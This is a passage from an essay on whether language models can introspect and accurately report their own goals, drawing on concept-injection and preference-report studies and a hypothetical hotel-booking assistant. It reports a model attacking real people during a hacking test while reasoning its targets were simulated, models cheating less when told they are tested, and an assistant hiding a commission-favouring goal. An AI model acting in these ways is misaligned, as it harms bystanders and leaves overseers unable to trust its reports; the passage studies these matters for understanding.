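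A model's reports can also look introspective because the answer is visible in its text. Models can sometimes correctly report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers told a model to write a "crazy" sentence, and it generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Another model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. Nisbett and Wilson set a similar standard for people.

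### Why the wrong answer is so often "apple"

Concept injection passes this test easily, since nobody could learn about the bread by reading the conversation. But it is less clear what the models detect.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm, in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. Qwen reported 53.9 per cent of the injections at the best layer for detection, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer.

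The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to them, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They compare the wrong guesses with the confabulation that Nisbett and Wilson described in people. Even the models' correct guesses may come from the injection, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread whether or not it has noticed anything.

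Some of the detections may not be genuine either. With one of the more successful injection settings, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than this, so a tendency to say yes to odd questions does not explain all the detections. But Lindsey's control questions were probably too ordinary to reveal such a tendency.

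### A model told that it is obsessed

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel go further in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026). They first object to a different kind of experiment, in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then ask the model to work out from examples which group a new sentence belongs to. The sentences describe good and bad deeds, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her, so a model could sort them by their meaning, without any access to its activations.

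Singh and colleagues tested this by making the groups depend on the activations in an arbitrary way, unrelated to good and bad deeds. The accuracy of two Llama models fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. In another version, a simple classifier given only the input did at least as well as the models. This is a convincing objection to the original experiments, but it does not apply to concept injection.

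Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's concept injection trials contained either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. They added trials in which they told the model in the text that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, often reported injections in these trials too. When the models could choose between an injection, a manipulation through the text and no intervention, Llama scored close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, also failed.

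The three-way test is better evidence because a model that has just been told it is obsessed with bread can reasonably answer "injection" when the only other choice is "nothing". But even the three-way test shows only that the models cannot tell where an unusual state came from. They may still be able to detect the state, just as a woman may know she has a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop. Singh and colleagues accept this point and say they have not shown that models lack introspection.

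They still think that detecting injections would not show that a model has second-order states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers became too large. It would be reliable and grounded, but no more introspective than the thermometer. To find out whether a language model is doing anything more, one has to look at how it produces the report.

Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has access to their activations. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to reproduce the effect when the model had to both detect and name the concept, and suggests that Claude's success may come from Anthropic's training methods.

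### How the report comes about

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced the process in Gemma3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). By default, certain components push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates other components, in earlier layers, that suppress the ones promoting "No". Largely separate components in later layers name the concept, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

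This mechanism appears only after a model has been trained on which of two answers people prefer. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The trained model's tendency to refuse requests may also keep it from reporting some injections it detects. When Macar and colleagues disabled this tendency, the model reported 63.8 per cent of injections instead of 10.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

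In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a test with the critics in mind. They give the model ten labelled words and either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. The model must then give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text is the same either way, and only the first piece of the answer counts, so the model cannot use what it has already written as a clue.

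| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The accuracies are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and some of the individual results were bad. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, LLaMA reported an injection in 87 per cent of the trials that had none. Zou and colleagues also kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

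They then looked for the components responsible among the attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. They found "gate" heads that affect whether a model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads that affect where it says the change is. In one experiment, they set the gate heads' outputs to what they would be after an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs to what they would be after an injection at a different word. The models named the router's word in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate's word in only 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads' outputs were what they would be without an injection, the models reported a change less often, even if the router heads carried its location.

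Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection by Lindsey's criteria if the anomaly is in the model's own activations and the model's report depends on it internally and isn't a direct translation of it. They also give evidence against the suggestion that the models only register that some numbers are too large. When they injected random patterns of the same size as the concepts, the models located them less often than chance. The models also rarely gave the correct position when the concept's name was put into the text without an injection.

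This is good evidence that the reports are grounded and that the models do more than measure the size of a disturbance, but it is weaker evidence of second-order states. A burglar alarm may have one circuit that makes it ring and another that shows which window is open, and we do not conclude that it has thoughts about itself. Zou and colleagues also did not repeat the trials with text stating that the model is obsessed, so they have not shown that their models can distinguish an injection from a suggestion.

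A later paper, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution. To test how hard it is to locate an injection, the researchers injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find the affected sentence from the activations of OLMo 3 32B, a model with published versions from every stage of its training. Before any training, when the model's weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of basic training, the model's answers were right 89.6 per cent of the time.

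So an injection leaves a trace that is easy to find, even for a model with no general ability to inspect itself. The early results also show that information can be present in a model's activations long before the model can report it.

### From a passing thought to a lasting goal

The experiments support the conclusion that, in some models, a change in the activations can cause the model to report correctly that something has changed, and sometimes where or what the change is, without reading this in any text. This is a form of privileged access, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of AI systems, rightly describes such access as possible for certain tasks rather than universal or reliable.

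Nothing like self-intimation holds for these models. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it in the activations that produced the model's answer. The model could also learn to name the state without error, but without such training it reported the state hardly more often than in comparable trials without the injection. Whether or not the model felt anything, its state was much like Ann's spite in that it affected behaviour but barely affected reports.

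These results fall far short of showing that a model knows its motives. A pattern for bread is neither a belief nor a desire, and a model that reports it has not explained why it did anything. The experiment with the inserted word comes closest, but it concerns whether the model meant to say "bread", not what it wanted to achieve by saying it.

A lasting goal would also be harder to detect than an injected concept. The injection is a sudden change that doesn't fit the conversation, whereas a goal trained into a model's weights may affect its activations in every conversation. If models detect mainly what is unusual, they would miss such a goal, as people stop hearing a refrigerator's hum. A goal, like Katherine's desire for another child, is also partly a tendency, so a model might not discover it by inspecting its activations at one moment.

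There is little evidence about whether models know their own tendencies, and it is not encouraging. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give way when challenged, although it was better at predicting the second letter of its own answers. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model they had trained to make choices could act on its new preferences well before it could describe them accurately.

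## A language model asked what its goals are

A travel agency uses a language model to book hotels for its customers. The manager, Priya, asks the model what its goals are, and it replies that its goal is to find every customer the best room for their money. Priya likes this answer and thinks of putting it on the agency's website.

The assistant's answer is evidence that it has this goal only if it would be more likely to give that answer with the goal than without it. If it would give the same answer either way, Priya has learned nothing about its goals, even if the answer is true. She also has to decide what she means by "goal".

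### What Priya might be asking

Priya might mean a disposition, a tendency that shows in the hotels the assistant books. Not every tendency is a goal. If the assistant usually picks the hotel at the bottom of the list, it has a bias like the one in the stocking experiment. It is more natural to speak of a goal when a system keeps reaching the same result by different means. For example, the assistant might look up current prices elsewhere when the agency's price list is out of date, and check whether the customer could travel a day later when the cheapest hotel is full. If Priya is asking about a disposition, the answer is a claim about the assistant's bookings, so she can check it against them.

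She might instead mean a commitment, as Helen's belief that she was well was. A few expensive bookings would not then show that the answer was false. How the assistant responded when Priya pointed them out would matter more. It would probably apologise, since language models apologise readily. But it may begin its next conversation with no record of the last one and book the same expensive hotel again. The apology means little unless it affects later bookings, for example through a note that the assistant reads before each one. If Priya puts the answer on the website, customers can hold the agency to it, but then the commitment is the agency's.

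Or she might mean a role. The model's developers trained it to speak as a helpful assistant, and the agency may have instructed it to put customers first. Its answer is then good evidence of the role it is playing, just as "I want the crown" is good evidence that an actor is playing Macbeth, but not that he wants a crown. A role can still affect what a system does. Unlike an actor playing a thief, a program playing one can do harm if it has the agency's passwords.

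The assistant could describe itself as thrifty, apologise for every expensive booking and still favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. If Priya wants to know what will happen to her customers' money, she should find out what it is disposed to do.

### Macbeth buys a flat

Priya does not know what dispositions her assistant has, so she cannot easily tell whether it describes them correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a disposition into a model and then asking about it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples. The examples showed risky or cautious behaviour without describing it, so the models could not simply repeat a description from them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could then say with significant accuracy whether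 they were risk-seeking or risk-averse.

Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more detail. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, to make choices on behalf of a hundred characters. Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators, and every choice involved five features. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher total

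w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is the option's score on a feature and each w is the weight the character gives to that feature.

Suppose there were only two features, and Macbeth gave a weight of 60 to size and −90 to ceiling height. A big flat with high ceilings might score 0.8 for size and 0.9 for height, which gives 48 − 81 = −33. A smaller flat with low ceilings might score 0.5 and 0.2, which gives 30 − 18 = 12, so Macbeth would take the smaller one. The models were given fifty choices by each character but not the weights.

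The researchers then gave the models new choices and inferred their weights statistically, much as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 and 0.50 respectively. The reports were far from perfect but still quite informative, since squaring these correlations shows that they accounted for between 25 and 30 per cent of the variation in the actual weights.

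The models could not have got this result from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them. The researchers put the same questions to the models without fine-tuning, and those answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models could not have worked out their preferences by rereading their choices either, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

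Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports about half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with a hundred new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These figures are close to some that Morris and colleagues found for people, although the people had not practised on correct answers.

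The preferences in these experiments belonged to Macbeth and Thor, so the models were describing how they would choose in a role. That is useful to Priya, whose assistant also plays a role. But the experiments don't show that a model can report a goal it would pursue whichever character it played.

Plunkett and colleagues also do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning may have separately made a model choose low ceilings for Macbeth and say that Macbeth likes them.

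### The menu and the soup

A language model's report of its preferences is grounded only if the preference that guides the model's choices also produces the report. An ungrounded report might still be accurate, just as a menu might be accurate even if nobody checks it against the food. Suppose a menu correctly says that the soup contains leeks. Perhaps someone checks the pot every morning and updates the menu, or perhaps the owner wrote the recipe and the menu at the same time five years ago. If the cook switches to onions, someone will correct the menu only in the first case.

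Atkinson and colleagues tested for this by repeating the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose workings anyone can examine. They kept each model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Early in training, the largest model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to report its preferences even though the researchers had trained it only to choose.

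Smaller models did not reach that point. Two of them learned to choose well, but their reports of what they preferred ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

To see what had changed in the largest model, the researchers removed the adapter from one group of layers at a time. In the later, accurate version, the preferences seemed to be stored five or six layers earlier than before. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it is available early enough for the layers that put it into words to use it.

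The researchers tested the idea on a medium-sized model with forty layers. When they trained an adapter on all forty layers, the model reported its preferences badly. Training only the first ten, fifteen or twenty layers made the reports much more accurate, while training only later layers produced reports that were no better than chance, and sometimes worse. This is the most convincing part of the paper, because the researchers controlled where the model could store its preferences and found that this affected the reports.

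They then looked for a way to tell which models report accurately without reading their reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on top of the early, inaccurate version of the large model and another on top of the later version. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

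The estimates could have been misleading, so the researchers also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed only an eighth to a twelfth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share. One would expect this if the same stored preference produced both the choices and the reports.

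However, all the accurate models were copies of the later version with something added, and all the inaccurate ones were copies of the early version, so longer training might explain some of the difference. Looking only at the early version, Atkinson and colleagues found that it reported some characters' preferences more accurately than others, but the correlation between this accuracy and the similarity of the two patterns was only about 0.20.

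The two groups' scores also overlap, so a low score is not strong evidence that a particular model is wrong about itself. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator". It would be like Ann if she had read in her horoscope that she acted out of spite and, for that reason, told everyone so. She would be right, but her spite would have nothing to do with her saying it.

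### Why the assistant might say it anyway

The researchers could check every report because they had chosen the weights themselves. Priya cannot check her assistant's answer this way, and the assistant might give the same answer whatever its goals were.

A language model asked what its goals are may be repeating what it has read. Its training text contains many descriptions of helpful assistants and many stories about machines that want to take over the world, so it can give either kind of answer without using any information about itself. The answer may still be right, because the same common sense can shape both what a model does and what it says it does. Atkinson and colleagues think this is probably why most of their models described their choices better than chance before any fine-tuning. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that strangers guessed the influences on people's judgements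 as accurately as the people themselves did.

Training may also have rewarded the answer itself. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people presumably prefer an assistant that says it wants to help them. If so, the assistant learned to give this answer whether or not it was true. It need not be lying, any more than a shop assistant who says "Have a nice day" is.

Rewarding a model's answers can make its reports more accurate if the trainers know the truth, as it did when Plunkett and colleagues trained models on correct weights. But nobody has a list of correct answers to "What are your goals?" One could train a model on questions whose answers people can check and hope that it becomes more accurate about the rest. The improvement with Jean Valjean and the other new characters is slight evidence that this would work. But those questions were also about how a character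 weighs features, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training helps models report on quite different processes.

Finally, the assistant may suspect that it is being tested and change its answer as a result. Another model might notice this by reviewing the assistant's actions and written reasoning, which is how people typically use one AI agent to monitor another, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), the technical report behind that article, concludes that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

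A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that, in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, its model Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. This criticism is reasonable, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test calls for a different correction from one that becomes more talkative.

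*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was told outright that it was being tested. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes these results as very tentative. If they are right, Priya has a further problem, because an assistant that knows it is being watched may change its bookings as well as its answers.

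### A confession and a denial

Suppose Priya thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant has a goal of favouring hotels that pay commission, and she asks it. Suppose also that an assistant with this goal would admit it 30 per cent of the time, and one without it would falsely admit to it 1 per cent of the time. If the assistant admits to the goal, the probability that it has it rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.009), or about 77 per cent. If the assistant denies it, the probability falls only to about 7 per cent.

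A confession can be strong evidence even if a denial is almost no evidence, because training usually leads assistants to deny having the goal whether or not they have it. But a confession is weaker evidence if the question invites it. If Priya asks the assistant to be honest about its dark side, it may produce a speech like one from a science-fiction story. If assistants without the goal confessed 20 per cent of the time, a confession would raise the probability that this assistant has the goal to only about 14 per cent.

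Priya should next look at what the assistant does. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows why its statements are not enough. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

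The model's answers to the direct question were about consequences, not goals, but anyone who had relied on them to predict its behaviour would have been badly wrong. A report of a goal could mislead in a similar way if the question leads the model to produce information that doesn't affect what it does when nobody asks.

Priya should therefore examine ordinary bookings in which her two hypotheses predict different choices, such as those where the cheaper hotel paid no commission. Fifty bookings in which the best hotel also paid the most commission would not help her decide between the hypotheses. She should prefer records of real customers to staged requests, since the assistant may recognise staged ones.

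Priya could also test whether the assistant's report of its goals adds anything to an outsider's guess. Binder and colleagues compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with another model's predictions, and she could do the same with reports of goals. If another model that knows only that this is a hotel-booking assistant gives the same answer, the assistant's answer may still be true, but she has no reason to think that it came from anything inside the assistant.

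The model's developers could help her go further by fine-tuning a copy to prefer hotels with swimming pools, using only examples of bookings, and then asking it about its goals. If the copy still said it cared only about value for money, she would have reason to think the answer was fixed. If it mentioned pools, that would be some evidence that its reports follow its dispositions, though the training might have changed the bookings and the reports separately. The developers could then look for parts of the model that contribute to both, as Atkinson and colleagues did.

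Even if Priya is going to check the bookings, she needs the assistant's report because she can only check for goals she has thought of. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that researchers use self-reports as hypotheses to investigate. For example, the assistant might say that it avoids hotels with few photographs. Priya might never have thought of that herself, but she could test it in an afternoon.

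### Marta goes to the cinema

Suppose the assistant confesses to its goal, the bookings confirm it, and a customer learns that she paid too much because of that goal. She will probably blame the agency rather than the assistant. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, ask what, if anything, justifies this reluctance to blame machines. They observe that someone who loses his savings through a stockbroker's decisions will hold the broker responsible, but if a program made the same decisions, he is more likely to blame the programmer. Yet programmers often do not know what rules a program has learned.

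Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller go through the usual conditions of responsibility to see which ones an artificial system could not meet. They take the control condition to require that an agent can notice and respond to reasons for and against an action. For example, a system could detect that a swimmer was waving and shouting, and call for help. Some critics say a program's designers are the real source of what it does. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that people are not the ultimate source of their own actions either, and that some leeway in deciding what to do is enough.

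The knowledge condition, as in the case of John and the treadmill, may require awareness of the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think awareness of consequences and alternatives poses little difficulty for a system, since programs already predict the results of buying and selling shares better than people do. They also think a system could represent moral significance, because this requires only a function that assigns a label such as "right" or "wrong" to each action in each set of circumstances.

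This seems too quick. A man who had memorised such labels but had no idea why cruelty was labelled wrong would lack something that matters to blame. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider a similar objection, that artificial systems cannot express moral meaning through their actions because they do not understand what makes wrong acts wrong. They reply that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation, so such systems might be able to hold a moral one too. Current models are much better at conversation, but it is not obvious that a model able to discuss an apology well could also owe one.

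They think the serious difficulty is awareness of the act, because an agent must be aware of the act as her own. In their example, Marta takes a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, looks in the mirror and sees no change because the light is bad. She goes out to the cinema, although she has COVID-19 and believes that infected people should stay at home. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she can believe what the neighbour says, disapprove of it and keep walking. She is not to blame, because she does not know what she would express by saying, "*I* am going to the cinema with COVID-19."

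Philosophers call such thoughts first-person or *de se* thoughts, from the Latin for "about oneself". No amount of other information seems to guarantee that someone has one. Adapting an argument by David Lewis, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine that the robots C-3PO and R2-D2 know every impersonal fact about the place they are in, including that C-3PO is talking and R2-D2 is beeping. C-3PO could still not know which of the two robots it is. Giving it a special name or tag for itself would not help, because it would still have to know that the tag was its own. If this is right, using the word "I" is not enough to give Priya's assistant first-person thoughts.

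What would be enough depends on which theory of first-person thought is correct. Some philosophers explain it in terms of conscious experience. If they are right, we must know whether an artificial system could be conscious before we can say whether it could be responsible. Sebastián has suggested elsewhere that the basic form of first-person thought comes from the role some states play in maintaining an organism. In that case, a machine that maintained itself might qualify, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why such a machine could not exist. Other philosophers deny that first-person thoughts are a special kind of thought. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that, if so, the reluctance to treat machines as moral agents may be unjustified.

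Marta's case makes it plausible that responsibility requires first-person awareness. It is less clear that this awareness is the main thing machines lack, given how little moral understanding the argument demands. First-person awareness also requires much less of Marta than the necessity claim does. She has to know that she is the one going to the cinema, but not whether she is going to see the film or to annoy her sister. Ann met this requirement too, since she never doubted that she was the one reporting Ben.

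### Reports without responsibility

Even a perfectly accurate report of its goals would not make the assistant responsible. Atkinson and colleagues compared two versions of the largest model they studied. Both made most of their choices as intended, but only the later version could describe its preferences well. The main difference they found was that the later version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier. If it makes no sense to resent the early version for its choices, it is hard to believe that this change would make resentment appropriate. Bilgrami could agree, because he holds that responsible agents must know their motives, not that anything that can report its motives is responsible.

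The assistant also doesn't have to be a responsible agent for its report to be useful. When a toddler says that her ear hurts, a doctor looks in her ear, even though nobody would hold her responsible if she were wrong. The doctor only needs to think that an ear infection would make the toddler more likely to say it.

Priya has less reason to believe the assistant than Katherine's husband, Simon, had to believe Katherine. Simon could believe that Katherine wanted another child partly because she would have to answer for saying so and would try to live up to it. Unless the assistant can be answerable in the same way, Priya can rely on its reports only if its goals cause them, which she can only learn by testing. If she puts its answer on the website without looking at a single booking, and her customers overpay, they can resent her because she knew she hadn't checked.
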